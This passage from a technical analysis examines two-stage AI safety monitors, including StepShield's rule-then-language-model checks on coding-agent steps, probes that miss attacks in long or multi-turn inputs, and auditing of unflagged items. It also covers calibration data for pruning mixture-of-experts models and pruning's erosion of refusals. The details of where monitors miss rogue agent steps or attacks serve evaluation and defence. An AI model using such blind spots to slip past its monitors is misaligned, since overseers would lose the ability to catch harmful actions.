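For an item that reaches the second stage, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). On about 7,000 recorded attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier also worked better than averaging two classifiers. But the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason to have a second stage check what it flags.

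Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests. The two-classifier cascade refused less than the probe-first system. Some refusals may be correct, so these rates are upper limits on false alarms.

The evidence that the probe-first system is harder to defeat is weak, because it rests on a single vulnerability that testers found in 198,000 attempts. If the system were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, testers would find one or none in that many attempts about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, they would do so about 12% of the time. The researchers also ran the new system on a month of real traffic, without acting on its verdicts, to measure the share passed on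 and the refusal rate. They measured misses only on the testers' attempts, so the share of real problems that the probe fails to pass on in ordinary use is unknown.

### The saving in StepShield

A cascade can save money and still not be worth using. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that check each step a coding agent proposes before the step runs. The cascade starts with 847 text-matching rules, which cost nothing. If the rules give a confident verdict of harmful or harmless, that verdict is final. The remaining 25.8% of steps go to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, at $0.0003 each, so the cascade costs 74.2% less than using the model on every step.

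The saving is real, but the cascade was much less accurate on the 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs in the main test.

| | Rogue runs detected | False alarms on clean runs | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 77.8% | $0 |
| Language model alone | 95.4% | 5.6% | $0.30 |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | $0.077 |

Over 1,000 runs of average length, 81 of them rogue (the proportion in the study's larger dataset), the cascade would save $2.83. But it would miss about 20 rogue runs instead of 4 and raise about 408 false alarms instead of 51. Reviewing the extra alarms would cost far more than the saving. The cascade's alarms were also badly timed. Among the rogue runs it detected, only 40% of alarms came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it, compared with 89% for the language model. On average, the cascade raised the alarm 2.7 steps before the first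 harmful step, because the rules often reacted to harmless steps.

The rules often give wrong verdicts with high confidence, and those steps are never sent to the language model. Sending it the rules' high-confidence alarms too would remove many false alarms, but it would take more calls to the model and would not recover harmful steps that the rules had passed with high confidence. Sending only uncertain cases to a second monitor works when the first monitor's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

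### When the inputs change

An operator sets the thresholds on one sample of inputs, and a different mix of inputs can change both the share passed to the second monitor and the share missed. Kramár and colleagues measured this by testing probes on texts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They had trained the first three probes in the table only on short texts.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
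|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| The researchers' selected design | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The first two probes make opposite errors on long texts. Averaging can miss a harmful request because it gives little weight to any one request, while taking the maximum can flag harmless text because a longer text has more chances to score high by accident. If each stretch of harmless text has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, a text with 100 independent stretches has a 9.5% chance of being flagged.

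In a cascade with the same thresholds, these false alarms are harmless items passed to the costly monitor. At 100,000 items a day and $0.04 per check, switching entirely from short to long texts would raise the second probe's bill from about $40 to $540 a day, even if long texts cost no more to check, and the operator would notice the increase. With the first probe, the bill would halve and nearly every attack would go undetected.

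A gradual change would be harder to spot. Suppose long texts grow from 1% to 20% of traffic, and attacks are equally common in long and short texts. With the first probe, the share of harmless items passed on falls slightly, from 1.04% to 0.94%, but the share of attacks missed rises from 14.5% to 30.8%.

Better probe designs and training on long texts both reduce the problem, though using long texts made training 22 times as expensive in this study. Neither covers every kind of change in the input. The selected probe handled long texts well but missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns.

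StepShield's rules raised false alarms on 18.6% of clean runs built from the templates used to develop them, but on 77.8% of clean runs built from new templates. Felicia and colleagues report that the cascade's savings stay between 73% and 75% as the share of rogue runs varies from 1% to 20%. This shows that the cost doesn't depend much on how common rogue runs are, but gives little evidence of what happens when agents start doing different work.

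### Auditing items below the threshold

The costly monitor's verdicts can reveal false alarms by the cheap one, but they can't reveal problems among the items it never examined. To estimate those, the operator has to check a random sample of unflagged items. If a sample of m items contains x problems, the estimated number missed is

x / m × number of unflagged items.

In the running example, 95,000 items a day go unflagged, and ten of them are real problems. Checking 1,000 of the unflagged items at random costs $40 and has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten, so finding none is weak evidence that few problems were missed. When a random check of m items finds no problems, the 95% upper limit on the problem rate is about 3/m. Here that is 0.3%, or up to 285 hidden problems a day.

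Sampling for longer gives a more useful answer. After 30 days, the operator has checked 30,000 items for $1,200 and should have found about three of the month's 300 hidden problems. With exactly three finds, the 95% confidence interval for the number hidden runs from about 60 to 830. Since the first stage forwarded 2,700 problems that month, this interval implies that it caught between 76% and 98% of all the month's problems. That range is still wide, but it is narrow enough to reveal a first stage that had stopped working on much of the traffic.

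The operator can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed problems are more likely. The operator then has to weight each problem found by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the operator checks one in five items near the threshold and one in 200 elsewhere, a problem found near the threshold counts as five and one found elsewhere counts as 200. Items with the lowest scores still need some checks, because a change in inputs can cause problems to score that low. Long conversations need their own sample if they are a small part of traffic.

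The costly monitor also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, 30,000 checks will produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real problems, so people have to confirm what it finds. Both monitors also tend to miss some of the same problems. People can find some of these by reading a sample of the items the costly monitor clears, or by running a different kind of monitor on them.

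Confirmed problems can also help retrain the probe. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes significantly with as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting, half of them high-stakes. An audit that finds three problems a month would take more than five months to supply the 16 real problems needed for a similar set. The items already passed on would supply them much faster, but only from the kinds of problem that the probe can already detect.

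## Errors made while choosing the subset

An operator with a sound criterion can still choose a poor subset, because they have to estimate the criterion from a limited sample of inputs. The sample may be too small to rank the candidates reliably, or it may leave out inputs that matter.

### How luck flatters the winner

Suppose an operator has 12 judges and wants a panel of five. There are 792 possible panels, and the operator measures all of them on 400 items with known answers. If a panel is right 83% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of

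√(0.83 × 0.17 / 400) ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

Suppose all 792 panels have a true accuracy of 83%. Some will score higher than that on these 400 items by chance. If the estimates were independent, the highest would be about 3.2 standard errors, or 6 points, above the true value on average. The panel with the highest score would then appear to be 89% accurate but would score about 83% on new items.

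The real exaggeration is smaller because the panels overlap. Two random panels of five share two judges on average, so chance errors that raise one panel's estimate often raise the other's. If the estimates for every two panels had a correlation of 0.5, the exaggeration would be 6 × √0.5, or about 4.2 points. Using 1,600 items instead of 400 would halve it. Comparing fewer options also reduces it, but picking the best of 12 equally good single judges would still produce an exaggeration of up to about 3 points.

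If all the panels are equally good, only the reported accuracy is wrong. But if one panel is better, another can score higher by chance. If one panel were 85% accurate, the other 791 were 83% accurate, and the estimates were independent, the best panel would score highest only about 2% of the time.

The results for Apollo Research's best panels of judges may be exaggerated in this way. Turkmen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their panels on one set of statements and testing them on another.

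Measuring the same subset twice can give quite different scores. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* removed the same neurons from a model in two ways that should be equivalent, by deleting them and by setting their weights to zero. In one case, the model solved 125 of 164 programming problems with the neurons deleted and 134 with their weights set to zero. Over all 36 such comparisons, the typical gap was about 1.8 points, as large as some of the reported differences between selection methods.

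### Abilities that the calibration data doesn't use

A larger sample reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the sample contains the wrong kind of text. REAP scores an expert by averaging its weighted output over the calibration tokens that reach it. If no calibration token reaches an expert, its score is zero and REAP deletes it first, even if it is important for other inputs.

Models rely on different parts for different subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models and compared the top 6.25% for different samples of text. Two samples from the same domain, such as medicine, shared 58–74% of these neurons. Samples from different domains shared only 15–24%, so calibrating on one domain would miss most of the top neurons for another.

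The same study tested two models that REAP had already pruned.

| Test | Qwen3-30B, full | Half the experts removed | GLM-4.7-Flash, full | A quarter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 88.0 | 85.2 | 80.6 | 79.4 |
| MATH | 96.0 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.5 | 50.2 | 72.4 | 61.6 |
| CMMLU (general knowledge in Chinese) | 83.8 | 43.6 | 72.2 | 55.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 51.5 | 19.2 | 48.5 | 45.5 |

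Both models could still write programs and solve mathematics problems, but on six multiple-choice tests Qwen3-30B retained only 67% of its performance and GLM-4.7-Flash 86%. The researchers describe this as keeping generation at the expense of question answering. But Qwen3-30B also lost most of its score on GPQA, which also required written answers, so the model may have lost knowledge rather than the ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

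Calibration data is a plausible cause, but the study didn't vary the data that REAP used. It did vary the data for its own method, RAMPr, which removes individual neurons instead of whole experts. RAMPr scores a neuron by combining its activation, its expert's routing weight and the size of its output weights. With RAMPr calibrated on eleven kinds of text and half of Qwen3-30B's neurons removed, the model scored 4.0% on MBPP and retained 91% of its multiple-choice performance. Calibrating only on the five kinds that involve writing out an answer raised the MBPP score to 66.8% and lowered multiple-choice retention to 80%. The second sample had fewer than half as many texts, so the improvement didn't come from having more data.

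RAMPr sometimes does better than REAP and sometimes worse. One version of RAMPr adjusts for each domain's total score and protects neurons important to any single domain. With a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash removed, this version averaged 71.9% over eleven tests, compared with 69.0% for REAP. With half of Qwen3-30B removed, the better version of RAMPr averaged 52.7%, compared with 60.8% for REAP.

*Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) tested REAP's calibration data by removing 30% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B and changing only the calibration text. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model scored 71.3% after calibration on REAP's official mixture and 28.1% after calibration on C4, a collection of general web text. But on MBPP, another programming test, it scored 14.8% with the mixture and 52.4% with C4. Using only one of these tests would therefore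 have been misleading about which calibration data preserves programming ability.

Calibration data that closely matches the test can make pruning look almost harmless. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that with half its experts removed after calibration on mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B scored 89.8% on GSM8K, compared with 89.1% for the full model. Like OptEP's results, these scores don't measure the model's other abilities.

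### Languages missing from the sample

Engineers usually calibrate expert pruning on English text. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tested how this affects Lithuanian, which makes up only 0.17% of a recent web archive. They used REAP to make 48 pruned versions of four models, calibrating on English, Lithuanian or an equal mixture. They then asked the same 900 reading-comprehension questions in both languages.

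The median loss was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian when a quarter of the experts were removed using English calibration. Qwen3-30B lost only one point in English, so an engineer who tested only in that language would have missed the fall in its Lithuanian accuracy from 89.9% to 22.3%, slightly below chance.

This table shows how many more points the models lost in Lithuanian than in English, on average.

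| Calibration language | A quarter of experts removed | Half removed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.5 | 30.6 |
| Lithuanian | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Equal mixture | 5.6 | 6.2 |

A small gap between the two languages can mean that the model does badly in both. With half its experts removed, Gemma 4 did no better than guessing in Lithuanian with any of the six calibration sets, and it also failed in English with four of them.

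English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90–94% of the same experts, so most of the damage came from the few choices that differed. In the last layers, 55–72% of expert selections for Lithuanian text went to eight experts, compared with 19–39% for English, and English calibration removed some of those experts. Lithuanian calibration did little harm to English. It made the models slightly worse at predicting English text, but their English comprehension averaged 2.5 points better than after English calibration.

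In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), Salim, Wu and colleagues pruned GPT-OSS-20B and found that, for seven widely used languages, calibrating on English worked about as well as calibrating on the matching language when pruning was moderate. English calibration did worse under heavier pruning.

The two studies are compatible. All seven languages have much more text online than Lithuanian, and GPT-OSS-20B is an unusual model. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) found in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* that the model's router spreads weight almost evenly over all the experts, probably because of an unusually strong load-balancing penalty. No expert stands out as essential or dispensable, so the choice of language may matter less. Salim and colleagues' pruned models also scored higher than the full model on both tests used to compare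 calibration sources, so those scores may not measure the damage from pruning well.

### The limits of a mixed sample

Adding the missing languages or subjects to the calibration text often helps. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (Pandhare and Dhoka, 2026) chose layers to remove from three small models using Block Influence, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream. Rankings based on English and on Indian-language text had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but they differed at the bottom, the only part that determines which layers are pruned. The six layers chosen for removal from Qwen2.5-1.5B included layer 26 when the ranking used English text, but layer 13 instead when it used Hindi, Marathi or Tamil text.

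Calibrating on equal amounts of English, Hindi and Marathi, with the same total amount of text, reduced the average rise in perplexity on the three Indian languages from 89% to 31%. It also helped with Tamil, which was not in the mixture. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the mixture led to the removal of a different pair of layers, which helped with Hindi and Marathi but made Tamil perplexity 17.5 times as high as it was with the English-based choice. Both choices damaged this model so badly that neither would have been usable.

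*AIMER* (2026) reports that no mixture was best across models, pruning rates and abilities, though adding code to web text often preserved programming ability and adding web text often helped with other tasks. The AIMER method needs no mixture because it ranks experts from their weights alone. This removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but it also means the choice of experts can't be adapted to a known purpose.

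Another approach is to protect whichever subject would lose most. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' method, MESA, uses calibration text from six domains and calculates

loss for a domain = routing weight on the deleted experts / total routing weight,

using only that domain's tokens. It raises the scores of experts that serve the domain with the greatest loss, chooses again, and repeats this for 20 rounds. When a quarter of GPT-OSS-20B's experts were deleted, MESA scored 65.5% on GPQA, compared with 47.7% for REAP and 64.5% for the full model. But REAP scored 73.3% on competition mathematics and MESA only 63.3%. MESA can also protect only the domains that someone included in the calibration data.

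### Losing refusals

A general measure such as perplexity may barely reflect whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) measured refusals after removing layers from several families of small models. The full models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts and the shortened ones refused 29–51%, with a drop in every family.

Retraining can restore refusals, but only if the training data includes suitable examples. A shortened Qwen model retrained on a mixture that included safety examples behaved much like the original, which refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. When another method of dividing up the training data left out safety examples, the retrained model refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but also only 50% of unsafe ones. Testing it only for unnecessary refusals would have shown a large improvement and missed the drop in refusals of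 unsafe prompts.

Engineers can also take refusals into account when choosing what to remove. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that protects the parts of a model that seem to matter for refusing harmful requests. With this method, at a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat accepted 22% of the prompts it should have refused, down from 35%. The method didn't prevent all the damage, and it needs examples of the behaviour to protect.

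### How much calibration data is enough

More calibration text of the same kind doesn't always improve the choice. Salim and colleagues kept 24 of the 32 experts in each layer and found no consistent benefit from enlarging the calibration set beyond a small sample. Larger samples did help RAMPr when half the neurons were removed. Increasing the sample from one text per domain to 64 improved the version that adds up scores across domains in all four models tested. The results were less consistent under lighter pruning.

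*Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) tried between 2 and 512 samples on a model that handles images and text. The model's resistance to attacks peaked at about 64 samples and then declined. The researchers repeated the selection six times with 128 samples to check for noise. An engineer who picked 64 because it gave the best result would still need new test data, since that size may have scored best by chance.

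### Too little data to measure interactions

Joint selection needs more data than individual scoring because it has more quantities to estimate. A layer with 256 experts has 256 individual scores and 32,640 pair terms. If the router picked eight experts at random, a sample of 100,000 tokens would use each expert about 3,125 times but each pair only about 86 times. If both varied similarly from token to token, the error in a pair's average would be about six times the error in an expert's.

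Real routing is uneven, so some pairs of experts occur much less often than others. HOPE, Tseng and colleagues' pruning method, averages each pair term only over the tokens that use both experts, so a term based on two tokens has as much influence as one based on 2,000. Still, HOPE seems to have had enough data for its pair terms to be useful. It came last among five methods in only one of 54 conditions, and was never more than 4.5 points behind the best. An engineer with less data could shrink the terms for rarely seen pairs towards zero, which would bring the method closer to scoring each expert individually.

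The shortage is worse for Turkmen and colleagues' lookup of answer patterns, because the number of patterns doubles with each added judge. They had 8,000 general-knowledge statements to learn from.

| Models on the panel | Possible patterns | Statements per pattern | Error rate, greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 500 | 14.4% |
| 6 | 64 | 125 | 14.1% |
| 9 | 512 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1 | 17.1% |

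Turkmen and colleagues attribute most of the rise in errors to the lookup. This must be right for the last row, because there were only 13 models, which left nothing to choose.

Scarce data can distort the choice too, because small samples make answers look more informative than they are. For a true-or-false question, mutual information estimated from counts is too high by roughly

(number of patterns − 1) / (2 × number of items × 0.693) bits,

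provided that every pattern occurs reasonably often. With 400 items, this is 0.027 bits for four judges and 0.056 for five. A fifth judge who tosses a coin would therefore appear to add about 0.03 bits, as much as the weak but independent judge in the earlier example really added. A judge who nearly always repeats another's answers creates few new patterns and gets less of this false credit. With little data, a method designed to find useful differences between judges can thus favour an erratic judge over a good one, and simply taking the most accurate judges may be safer.

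### Checking the choice

An operator can look for these errors in four steps:

1. Before choosing, set aside some labelled data for testing.
2. Repeat the choice on different samples of the remaining data and record which candidates return.
3. Compare the chosen subset with random subsets of the same size.
4. Test abilities, languages and safety behaviour that the calibration data didn't cover.

Testing on separate data removes the winner's exaggerated score, but leaves less data for choosing. If the operator in the first example uses 200 items to choose a panel and 200 to test it, the standard error of each estimate rises from 1.9 points to 2.7. Repeating the split and averaging the results makes better use of the data. But each split may produce a different panel, so the average measures how well the selection method works rather than how accurate any one panel is. The test items also stop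 being independent if the operator uses them to compare ten methods and keeps the best. If all the data came from the same source, the test set will have the same gaps as the calibration set.

Repeating the choice on different samples shows whether it depends on a few particular texts, but only if the samples differ enough. Pandhare and Dhoka's single-language samples each took 150 of the same 200 passages, so any two shared about 112. Their mixed-language samples overlapped much less and still selected the same two layers of Llama every time, yet that choice was disastrous for Tamil, so a consistent choice can still be a bad one. Repeated searches can also return different circuits that work equally well, so inconsistency doesn't show that a choice is bad.

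Testing random subsets can reveal a fault in the measure itself. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed a quarter of GPT-OSS-20B's experts by several methods, then measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its accuracy on GSM8K.

| Experts removed | Perplexity (lower is better) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 88.9% |
| At random | 41 | 78.5% |
| By REAP | 145 | 89.3% |
| By MESA | 107 | 92.9% |

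Random removal had the best perplexity of any method, better even than the full model's, but the lowest accuracy. The two measures did not conflict on Mixtral, so perplexity may still be a reasonable guide for models with more selective routers. An operator also needs enough random subsets for a fair comparison. A subset that is no better than random has a 1 in 11 chance of beating ten random ones. With 19 random subsets the chance falls to 1 in 20, but beating them all is still a low standard for a method that is supposed to find the best subset.

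Tests outside the calibration data are the most direct way to find missing abilities, and they should cover more than one format. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared pruned models' accuracy in nine languages on multiple-choice questions and on questions where they had to write the answer themselves. Calibrating on all nine languages instead of English raised both scores, but the gap between them stayed at 43.6 to 43.8 points. An operator who used only multiple-choice tests would see the improvement but still greatly overestimate how often the model could answer without being shown the options.
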